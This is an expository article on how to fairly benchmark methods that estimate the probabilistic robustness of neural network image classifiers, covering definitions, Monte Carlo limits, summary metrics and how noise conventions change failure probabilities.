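# Comparing methods that estimate the probabilistic robustness of neural networks: what a fair benchmark requires

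## What probabilistic robustness is and what is being compared

Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the probability that a neural network still gives the correct answer after random noise disturbs its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a car's camera records a slightly different picture of the same stop sign each time, because the sensor adds noise and the light shifts. An engineer would want to know how often such changes make the network misclassify the sign. A PR of 0.999 means that about one disturbance in a thousand causes an error.

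More than a dozen papers propose methods for estimating this probability or a closely related quantity. The field has no common way to test these methods, so there is little basis for choosing among them.

### From a picture to a failure probability

A neural network that classifies images takes each image as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes a list $x$ of 784 numbers. The network computes a score for each of the $C$ classes, $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest score. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length that is added to $x$, so that the network receives $x + \delta$.

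Enough noise will make any image unrecognizable, so perturbations need a size limit. A norm measures their size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ contains every input $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range.

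The margin score measures how close the network is to a mistake. Suppose the network classifies the undisturbed picture correctly, as class $c$. For a disturbed picture $x'$, the margin score is

$$s(x') = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x') - z_c(x'),$$

the largest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. Take a handwritten 3 that scores 7.1 for "3" and 5.4 for its nearest rival, "8". Its margin score is −1.7. If noise moves the two scores to 6.0 and 6.2, the margin score becomes +0.2 and the network answers "8". A value of zero or more counts as failure. The score also separates near misses from comfortable successes, and rare-event methods such as multi-level splitting depend on that.

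The last ingredient is a perturbation distribution $\mu$, which fixes how likely each disturbance is. A common choice makes every point of the norm ball equally likely. The failure probability of the network at this one input is then

$$p = \Pr_{X' \sim \mu}\big(s(X') \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x') \ge 0\}\,\mu(x')\,dx',$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and PR is $1 - p$. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced this formulation. It works for any network whose score one can compute, and the property at stake need not be a class label. One of their examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft, where $s \ge 0$ means that the network has broken a rule meant to prevent collisions.

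### Does a failure exist, or how likely is one?

Most robustness research asks a harsher question. Adversarial robustness (AR) concerns whether *any* perturbation in the ball makes the network fail, however improbable it may be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, put the two definitions side by side. In slightly simplified notation, with $h(x)$ for the network's answer and $y$ for the correct one, they are

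$$\mathrm{AR}(x) = 1 - \sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta) \ne y\}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta) = y\}\big].$$

The supremum takes the worst case over the ball, so AR at one input is either 0 or 1, and a single bad perturbation makes it 0. PR is an average, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. A network that fails on half of all perturbations and a network that fails on one in a billion both have an AR of 0. If $\mu$ puts all its mass inside the ball, PR is never below AR.

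Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, also counts as worst-case research the search for the largest radius that contains no failure and for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most. Zhao warns that randomness in a method does not make it a PR method. Randomised smoothing, for instance, averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input, but it does so to certify a safe radius, which is a worst-case guarantee.

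Webb and colleagues raised two objections to the worst-case question. Once someone finds a counterexample, the answer is "not robust", which doesn't indicate how robust the network is. And when no counterexample exists, proving so can require more computation than is available. They give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. It will almost certainly fail on some inputs and will probably be too large to verify, but the manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability is below a threshold.

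The second complaint is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2018. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a contest whose benchmarks include large image networks and vision transformers, far beyond what Webb and colleagues thought verifiable. The first complaint still applies, because a faster proof tool still returns a yes or a no.

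Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective attacker, who does not draw perturbations at random, the distance to the nearest counterexample matters more than how common counterexamples are. The counterexamples may even lie in a region to which $\mu$ assigns probability zero, in which case PR would be exactly 1 for a network that an attacker can defeat every time. The argument from tolerable risk therefore holds only where perturbations arise by chance.

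The tolerable failure probability can also be very small. If the failure probability is one in a million per picture, a fleet of cars that processes a billion comparable pictures will have about a thousand failures. The values of $p$ that matter most for safety are often the hardest to measure.

### Estimating by counting

The integral for $p$ has no usable closed form for a realistic network. The obvious remedy is crude Monte Carlo: draw $n$ independent perturbations from $\mu$, run the network on each, and report the fraction that fail,

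$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{s(x'_i) \ge 0\}.$$

On average $\hat p$ equals $p$. Each draw is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$ and has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent tosses divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This formula includes neither the number of pixels nor the design of the network. That is the main strength of crude Monte Carlo and explains why other estimators are so often compared against it.

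It works poorly when $p$ is small. With 10,000 draws and a true $p$ of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.001, a tenth of $p$, which is good enough for many purposes. If $p$ is one in a million, the same number of draws gives a standard error of 0.00001, ten times $p$, and about 99 runs in 100 will contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of $p$ takes roughly $100/p$ draws, which is a hundred million when $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and a hundred billion when it is $10^{-9}$.

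Webb and colleagues ran into this limit with a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. They tested it on 500 properties that formal verification could settle. Violations exist for 172 of these, and the other 328 are safe. Crude Monte Carlo with ten billion draws per property found no violation for eight of the 172, so it classed them as safe. Their multi-level splitting method found violations of all 172 with far fewer samples.

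Ten billion draws took about three minutes on that tiny network, but five million draws took about an hour on an image network with two million parameters. At that speed, a hundred million draws would take twenty hours for a single image, and a hundred billion would take more than two years. These times would be shorter on faster hardware and longer for larger networks.

Crude Monte Carlo is adequate for estimating the failure rate over a whole test set. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, explain that a few fragile inputs dominate this rate and keep it large. But $p$ at a single robust input can be many orders of magnitude smaller, which is why specialised estimators are needed there.

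### Ranking networks and ranking estimators

"Benchmarking probabilistic robustness" can mean comparing networks or comparing estimators. To compare networks, a researcher applies one estimator to many networks and asks which network is the most robust. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 229 trained networks, using 100 random draws per test image throughout. To compare estimators, a researcher applies many of them to the same network, input and perturbation distribution, and asks which comes closest to the true $p$ for a given amount of computation. This second comparison requires a trustworthy reference value of $p$, which the first does not.

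An estimator can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. If it always reports half the true failure probability, it will rank any two networks correctly, but it would be dangerous to use for deciding whether a system meets a limit of one failure in a million. An estimator that is right on average but noisy may rank two similar networks incorrectly on a given run.

The two comparisons are easy to mix up because papers on estimators often use networks of supposedly known quality as a test. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand perturbations, saved a copy after each pass through the data, and checked whether their estimates improved as training went on. The estimates improved at radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 the estimated robustness began to fall after about twenty passes. Training had targeted radii only up to 0.1, so a real decline at 0.3 is quite plausible.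 Determining whether the network got worse or the estimator drifted would require an independent value of $p$ for the saved networks.

### The missing benchmark

Zhao describes comparing estimators as an open problem because the lack of a standardised framework for evaluating PR makes it hard to assess the methods accurately. Zhao argues that a benchmark needs well-defined reference metrics, models and datasets, along with "computationally feasible gold-standard baselines", meaning reference answers that are practical to compute. It should also be usable, reproducible and able to scale across models and datasets.

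Of the fifteen papers in Zhao's table, ten estimate PR at a single input. The others estimate an average over many inputs, a bound on how fast the output can change, or a measure of the worst tail of the loss. Twelve use noise within a norm ball, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters the characters of a text prompt. Accuracy figures from papers this different can't be compared directly, which is why the metrics come first. The gold standard is a separate problem, because $100/p$ draws take too much computation on the inputs where a better estimator would be most useful.

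As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a standard benchmark of PR estimators. Several neighbouring efforts supply parts of one.

The verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues comes closest in organisation. It has shared file formats, time limits and hardware of equal cost, and a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. This check does not work for probabilities, because a single input can prove that a failure exists but not that $p$ is $3 \times 10^{-7}$ rather than $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

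Test suites with reference probabilities now exist for language models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, assembled more than 300 events with probabilities down to $10^{-9}$ and an independently estimated reference value for each. In these events, the input is fixed and the model's choice of words is random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a problem closer in form to PR, estimating how often the model ranks a given word highest when the input text is random. They found that the order of the estimators can reverse depending on the scoring rule. Their own method often scored best when the rule treated over- and underestimates about equally, but a rival that tends to overestimate could score best when the rule penalized underestimates heavily.

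Most comparisons of methods for noisy inputs come from papers that introduce one of the methods. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests a new verifier against three earlier ones under Gaussian noise, checking whether the PR of each input reaches 0.95. For two of the older verifiers, it counts a result as a success only if the third or *BaB-prob* itself gives the same verdict, so some of the methods being compared also affect how others are scored. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a test case built on an image network, with a crude Monte Carlo run of fifty million draws as the reference. By the $100/p$ rule, such a run estimates $p$ to within about ten per cent only if $p$ is at least two in a million.

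Some of the tools for a benchmark also exist or are being developed. Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* contains crude Monte Carlo and two other estimators of failure under noisy inputs, but it doesn't include test problems with known answers. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, hosts a challenge from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. The challenge is based on the premise that brute-force sampling takes too much computation when the behaviour is rare, and that a network's internals can be studied. It is motivated by concern about hidden misbehaviour in capable AI systems, which is a very different problem from noise in images. *An Open-Source Benchmarking Pipeline for Rare-Event Estimation*, by Hefele, Morato and Straub at the Technical University of Munich, outlines a project that would define test problems, input distributions,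 reference solutions and evaluation budgets. These are nearly the same items as on Zhao's list, but the project is meant for engineering risk analysis in general rather than for neural networks.

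## Which probability is being estimated

"Probabilistic robustness" (PR) can refer to different quantities in different papers. One paper may report the PR of a single image, another the average PR over a test set, and a third the share of images whose PR is above a threshold. Papers also differ on which answer counts as correct and on how to treat images that the network misclassifies before any noise is added. Each choice changes the quantity being estimated, and some also change which network ranks first.

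### From one input to a test set

Most of these quantities start from the failure probability $p(x)$ at one input and its complement, $\mathrm{PR}(x) = 1 - p(x)$. The simplest summary of a test set of $N$ inputs is the mean,

$$\overline{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{PR}(x_i).$$

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, defined the same kind of average as an error rate,

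$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid X)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X') \ne Y\}\big]\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that produces pictures $X$ and their true classes $Y$. They named it the total statistical robustness metric, although a high value is bad. An average of averages is itself an average, so this is a single probability: pick a random picture, disturb it at random, and see whether the network errs. Someone who wants to know how many mistakes a fleet of cars will make in a year needs this number, provided that the test pictures resemble what the cars will meet. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one random perturbation per picture was often enough to estimate it accurately, because the errors at individual pictures cancel out over a large dataset.

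They argued for the average with a hypothetical medical example. Suppose one network withstands every permitted perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise often causes errors on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands every permitted perturbation on far fewer scans. That is a good argument against worst-case scores when noise is random. But with an average of 95%, every patient could face a 5% risk of misdiagnosis, or one patient in twenty could be certain to be misdiagnosed.

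A threshold separates those two cases. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{PR}(x_i) \ge 1-\rho\},$$

the fraction of inputs on which the network fails with probability at most $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, a picture passes if the network classifies at least 99% of its disturbed versions correctly. A picture at 98.9% counts for nothing and one at 99.1% counts in full.

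### How the summary changes the ranking

Two networks could be tested on the same 100 pictures. Network A has a PR of 1 on 99 pictures and 0 on the last, while network B has a PR of 0.98 on all 100.

| | Average PR | ProbAcc(0.01) | ProbAcc(0.05) | Lowest PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A is better on the average and far better on ProbAcc(0.01). B is better on ProbAcc(0.05), and on its worst picture.

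Which network is better depends on how the system uses the answers. B makes twice as many errors as A, but its errors are easier to correct. If the camera takes three frames with independent noise and the system uses the majority answer, B's failure rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%. Majority voting doesn't help A, because A misreads its one bad picture every time.

Real networks show the same kind of reversal. Robey and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with uniform noise in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.03). One network had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the network's loss in a series of small steps. With the same networks, pictures and noise, the ranking changed with the tolerance $\rho$. The ordinary network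 scored higher at $\rho = 0.1$, 86.35% to 83.18%, and narrowly higher at $\rho = 0.05$, but the PGD network scored higher at $\rho = 0.01$, 82.32% to 79.17%.

The average and ProbAcc are closely related. Seen as a function of $\rho$, ProbAcc is the cumulative distribution of the failure probability over the test set, since it gives the share of inputs with $p(x) \le \rho$. The area under that curve is the average PR:

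$$\overline{\mathrm{PR}} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)\,d\rho.$$

For network A, the curve stays at 0.99 until it reaches 1 at $\rho = 1$, so the area is 0.99. For network B, it is 0 below $\rho = 0.02$ and 1 from there on, so the area is 0.98. The relation also limits how much the two summaries can differ. If the mean failure probability is 0.001, at most a tenth of the inputs can have a failure probability above 0.01.

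Publishing the whole curve would avoid having to choose one tolerance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues make the same argument about worst-case robustness in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They point out that two networks may withstand all perturbations up to a chosen radius on about the same share of inputs, even though only one of them would fail at a slightly larger radius. So they estimated the largest safe radius for each input and compared the distributions. For 11 of 12 MNIST classifiers, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution. Their general definition of a robustness distribution allows any measure of robustness at an input, so it would also cover PR. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues already plot ProbAcc against $\rho$ as well as reporting the usual single values.

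### Tail measures

PR depends only on whether the network's answer is right, while tail measures also depend on how wrong it is. They measure this with the loss $\ell$, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class.

Robey and colleagues begin with the $\rho$-essential supremum,

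$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}\,\ell = \inf\{u : \Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}(\ell(h(x+\delta),y) > u) \le \rho\},$$

the smallest level that the loss exceeds on no more than a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. It is a worst case with the most damaging $\rho$ set aside. Because it is hard to minimise during training, they replace it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a continuous loss, CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, and one can compute it as

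$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell) = \inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\max(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\alpha$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the $\rho$-essential supremum, which makes it practical to minimise.

Suppose an input has 100 equally likely perturbations, with a loss of 0.1 on 98 of them, 2 on one and 6 on another. The average loss is 0.178 and the maximum is 6. At $\rho = 0.05$ the essential supremum is 0.1, because it ignores the worst 5% of perturbations and only 2% have a loss above 0.1. CVaR is the mean of the five worst losses, $(6 + 2 + 3 \times 0.1)/5 = 1.66$. Raising the largest loss from 6 to 60 would leave the essential supremum unchanged but increase CVaR to 12.46.

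Both measures simplify when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The essential supremum becomes 1 if $p(x) > \rho$ and 0 otherwise, so ProbAcc is one minus its average. CVaR becomes $\min(1, p(x)/\rho)$, which grows with the failure probability even within the tolerance. At $\rho = 0.05$, this difference reverses the order of A and B again. B has the better ProbAcc, but A has the better (lower) average CVaR, 0.01 against 0.4.

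With cross-entropy, CVaR is no longer a function of the failure probability. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten changes the loss but none of the network's answers, and therefore none of its PR values. Robey and colleagues also used CVaR as a test score, and the network they had trained to reduce CVaR scored best. This result shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence of how often the network fails. Zhao lists another variant, the entropic value-at-risk, which uses an exponential bound on the tail. An estimator of any of these measures needs its own test, because a reference value for $p$ does not provide one for the size of the losses.

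### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use the name "probabilistic robustness", but for a property of pairs of inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output as a list of real numbers, such as its probability for each class. With a radius $\epsilon$ and a tolerance $\rho$, their condition is

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\big) \ge 1-\rho.$$

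Zhao uses the term probabilistic Lipschitzness for the version that compares two inputs drawn from the real-world distribution. It is the probability that the outputs differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs, given that the inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which requires a function to obey such a limit everywhere.

The condition gives a yes or no for the whole network, given $k$, $\epsilon$ and $\rho$. It has no central picture, correct class or separate noise distribution, so a network that gives every input the same output satisfies it for every pair of inputs. It can also disagree with PR about individual cases. Suppose $k = 1$, two inputs are 0.1 apart, and the change in output is measured by its largest component. If the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer changes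 even though the output has moved by only 0.02, well within the limit of 0.1. If they move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.70 and 0.30, the change of 0.29 exceeds the limit, but the answer is still "cat".

Mangal and colleagues chose pairs of inputs because a check at selected inputs guarantees nothing about the others. This makes sampling harder. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small radius of each other, so even the conditioning event is rare.

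### Other meanings of similar words

Research on Bayesian neural networks uses "probabilistic robustness" for a probability over the network's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over them, and each draw $w$ gives a slightly different network $f_w$. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, define

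$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w}\big(\forall x' \in B_\epsilon(x):\; f_w(x') \in S\big),$$

where $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the norm ball around the input and $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The words "for all" make this a worst-case condition on the input. If every draw of the weights gave a network that failed on one perturbation in a million, $P_{\text{safe}}$ would be 0, while PR would be 0.999999 for each of those networks. Batten and colleagues compute lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ by searching for regions of weights that are provably safe. Their bounds are up to 40% tighter than earlier ones, but that result has no bearing on estimators of PR.

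Randomised smoothing is easier to confuse with PR, because it starts from nearly the same measurement. It builds a new classifier that returns whichever class the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input. Let $q > 1/2$ be the probability of that class under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard theorem then guarantees that the new classifier's answer stays the same for every shift of the input shorter than

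$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

in the $L_2$ norm, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.99$ the safe radius is about 0.58. The final result is a length, and it applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network still gives a different answer on one noisy input in a hundred.

### Correct by which standard?

The definition of PR refers to the "correct" answer, and there are several candidates for it. Wang, Webb and Rainforth distinguish three definitions of a failure at a disturbed input $x'$. Here $h$ is the network's answer and $c$ the true class:

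- prediction change, $h(x') \ne h(x)$: the answer differs from the network's own answer on the original input;
- corrupted instance, $h(x') \ne c(x)$: the answer differs from the true class of the original input;
- error region, $h(x') \ne c(x')$: the answer differs from the true class of the disturbed input.

The error-region definition is the most faithful if noise can change an image's true class, for example by turning a 3 into an 8. But researchers can rarely measure it, because nobody has labelled the perturbed images. Most work on probabilistic robustness uses one of the other two definitions.

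The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree whenever the network classifies the original picture correctly. When it does not, they can give opposite results. For example, if a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" with or without noise, the PR for that picture is 1 under the prediction-change definition and 0 under the corrupted-instance definition.

Webb and colleagues compared the network's prediction for each perturbed digit with its original prediction. Wang, Webb and Rainforth switched to the true class when they moved from one input to a whole dataset, because a useless network can pass the prediction-change test by always giving the same wrong answer. Zhao credits them with the dataset-level quantity but writes it with the original prediction, $f(x') = f(x)$. On ten equally common classes, a network that always predicts the same class has perfect robustness under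 Zhao's formula but a 90% error rate under Wang, Webb and Rainforth's. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues use the true class in their formula but describe PR as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. This smaller mismatch does not affect their scores, because they include only images that the network originally classified correctly.

Using the original prediction as the reference requires no labels, so an engineer can do it with pictures from the field. It also separates the effect of noise from the network's ordinary errors. It is a sound choice for measuring stability, but the true class is the better reference for a claim about safety, because a car that consistently misreads a stop sign is dangerous.

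### Inputs that are wrong from the start

Even when the true class is the reference, an author still has to decide whether the average should include pictures that the network misclassifies without noise. Robey and colleagues define ProbAcc over all inputs. Zhang and colleagues examined their code and reported a "potential evaluation inconsistency" because it included such pictures. To correct for this in *PRBench*, they computed average PR and ProbAcc over correctly classified pictures only, but kept the full test set for adversarial robustness.

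They argue that being "robustly wrong" is not a meaningful kind of robustness. One earlier paper they quote in support says the robustness of a misclassified input should be 0. Another requires an adversarial example to start from a correctly classified original.

The argument is right about prediction change, where an input with a stable wrong answer gets a PR of 1. It is weaker against the formula that Robey and colleagues published, which uses the true class, so an image that the network always gets wrong already has a PR of 0 and lowers the score. The first of the two quotations even supports that treatment, since an input that is given a robustness of 0 stays in the denominator. What Zhang and colleagues found in the code therefore looks more like a different convention than a mistake.

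The convention greatly affects the results. Zhang and colleagues publish clean accuracy (accuracy without noise) and average PR for a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the two gives the probability, over all test pictures, that the network is right both before and after the noise. The paper does not report these products, so the table below gives values calculated from its published figures. "Uniform noise" means training on randomly disturbed pictures.

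| Training | Clean accuracy | PR at 0.03 | Accuracy × PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Accuracy × PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| PGD adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

At radius 0.03, PGD training has the highest PR but the lowest product, almost ten points behind uniform noise, because its small gain in PR does not make up for its loss in accuracy. Uniform noise still leads at 0.08, by 85.6% to 82.1%, but PGD leads at 0.1, by 81.0% to 77.5%, and is well ahead of both other methods at 0.12. The conclusion in *PRBench* that adversarial training improves PR "for free" therefore holds at every radius for pictures the network already gets right, but when all pictures are counted, it holds in this comparison only when the noise is strong.

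The product leaves out pictures that the network misclassifies without noise but classifies correctly with it, so it slightly understates accuracy under noise. Measurements by Robey and colleagues suggest that the effect is small. They measured accuracy on noisy pictures directly, at about the same radius, and got 91.31% for standard training and 84.15% for PGD. The corresponding products are close, at 92.6% and 83.5%.

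ProbAcc is just as sensitive to this convention. At $\rho = 0.01$, Robey and colleagues report 88.55% for their CVaR training and 82.32% for PGD. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite order, with 92.56% for CVaR and 98.01% for PGD. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' figures by clean accuracy gives 83.2% for CVaR and 82.2% for PGD, which narrowly restores the original order. The PGD figures from the two papers then nearly match. The convention therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the CVaR figures still differ by more than five points, partly because the CVaR network in *PRBench* had a clean accuracy of 89.91%, against 93.82% in the original paper.

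A benchmark can reasonably leave out misclassified pictures. Misclassifying clean pictures and being sensitive to noise are different faults with different remedies, and multiplying clean accuracy by robustness to noise combines them in one number. *PRBench* lists clean accuracy in its own column, so a reader can see both. Bosman and colleagues also restricted their analysis of MNIST networks to correctly classified inputs.

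The averages are then hard to compare, because each network is evaluated on a different set of pictures. In the table, the average covers about 95% of the test pictures for the standard network and about 84% for the PGD network. The excluded pictures are probably harder than average, and a network can raise its average PR by misclassifying fragile pictures even without noise. Suppose that a network classifies 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, with a PR of 1 on 900 of them and 0.5 on the other 50. Its average PR is 0.974. If further training makes it misclassify those 50 without noise, its average PR rises to 1, although the network has become worse.

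The average over all pictures is the safer main figure for ranking networks, with clean accuracy and PR on correctly classified pictures reported beside it to show where the errors come from. The networks can also be compared only on pictures that all of them classify correctly. This tests every network on the same pictures but may leave out the most difficult ones.

Comparing estimators is simpler in this respect, because each test problem can be a single input with its own failure probability, so there is no need to agree on an average. But the problem must also specify the reference label. For the cat that the network always classifies as "dog", one program could return a failure probability of 0 and another could return 1, and each would be exactly right about the quantity it estimates.

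## How the choice of perturbations changes the answer

Two researchers can test the same network on the same picture with the same label and correctly report failure probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands, because they use different perturbation distributions $\mu$. A phrase such as "Gaussian noise of size 0.03" leaves much of $\mu$ unspecified. A full description gives the norm and radius of the ball, the distribution of the noise, how the noise depends on the picture, and what happens to draws that fall outside the ball or the valid range of pixel values.

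### A linear classifier under five kinds of noise

A linear classifier with two classes shows how large the effect is, because its failure probability takes only a few lines to calculate. Its margin score on a disturbed picture is

$$s(x+\delta) = w\cdot\delta - D,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per pixel and has an $L_2$ norm of 1. $D$ is then the straight-line distance from the undisturbed picture to the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. The classifier fails when $w\cdot\delta \ge D$. Suppose that $D = 2.887\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius of an $L_\infty$ ball, and that the picture has many pixels, none of which dominates the weights.

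Let the noise be independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ at each. The variance of $w\cdot\delta$ is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 = \sigma^2$. Since $w\cdot\delta$ is a sum of many small independent terms, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal, and

$$p \approx 1 - \Phi(D/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The only property of the noise left in this formula is its variance per pixel.

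For uniform noise on $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ the variance is $\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_{-\epsilon}^{\epsilon}u^2\,du = \epsilon^2/3$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ has variance $\epsilon^2$, but about 32% of its values lie outside the ball. A program can bring them inside in several ways, and each gives a different variance. Measured in units of $\epsilon^2$, the values that already lie inside contribute

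$$\int_{-1}^{1} z^2\varphi(z)\,dz = 0.683 - 2\varphi(1) \approx 0.199,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

- Clipping moves each outside value to the nearer limit, $\pm\epsilon$. This adds 0.317 and gives a variance of $0.516\epsilon^2$.
- Redrawing replaces an outside value with fresh draws until one lands inside. The variance is $0.199/0.683 = 0.291$ times $\epsilon^2$.
- Squashing passes every value through a smooth function, $\epsilon\tanh(\delta/\epsilon)$, and gives about $0.394\epsilon^2$.

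| Noise at each pixel | Variance | $D/\sigma$ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, unbounded | $\epsilon^2$ | 2.89 | $1.9\times10^{-3}$ |
| Gaussian, clipped | $0.516\epsilon^2$ | 4.02 | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| Gaussian, squashed | $0.394\epsilon^2$ | 4.60 | $2.1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Uniform | $0.333\epsilon^2$ | 5.00 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Gaussian, redrawn | $0.291\epsilon^2$ | 5.35 | $4.4\times10^{-8}$ |

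Clipping gives a failure probability more than 600 times as high as redrawing does, although a paper could describe either as "Gaussian noise in an $L_\infty$ ball". The normal approximation is inexact this far into the tail, but its error is small by comparison. For 784 pixels of equal weight, a standard correction lowers the estimated failure probability under uniform noise by about 4%.

Published work has no agreed convention for keeping perturbations within the size limit, even among three papers that have Zhao as an author. Zhao defines PR as an average over the draws that satisfy the limit, which amounts to redrawing any that exceed it. Wang and colleagues squash their learned noise with tanh. The results in *PRBench*, discussed below, are consistent with clipping.

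The scale of the noise also causes confusion. In adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a code library for attacking image classifiers, the parameter `noise_sd` sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise but the half-width of uniform noise. Changing the type of noise without changing the parameter would change the failure probability in the example by a factor of almost 7,000.

### The ball, its radius and the pixel range

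A perturbation radius means little unless the norm is also stated. With 784 pixels, uniform noise in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ typically has an $L_2$ length of about $16\epsilon$. In the example, an $L_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ does not reach the decision boundary, so the failure probability inside it is exactly zero. The $L_2$ radius would have to be about $16.2\epsilon$ to give the same result as the uniform noise in the table.

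The term "uniform noise" also leaves the norm unspecified. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses it for noise spread evenly over a ball in any $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_1$ version produces sparse noise like salt-and-pepper specks, while the $\ell_\infty$ version resembles the error from rounding a signal to fixed levels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses "uniform" for noise on the surface of an $\ell_2$ sphere. For images with hundreds of pixels, the sphere and the $\ell_2$ ball give nearly the same results, because almost all of the ball's volume is close to its surface. The $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, gives very different results.

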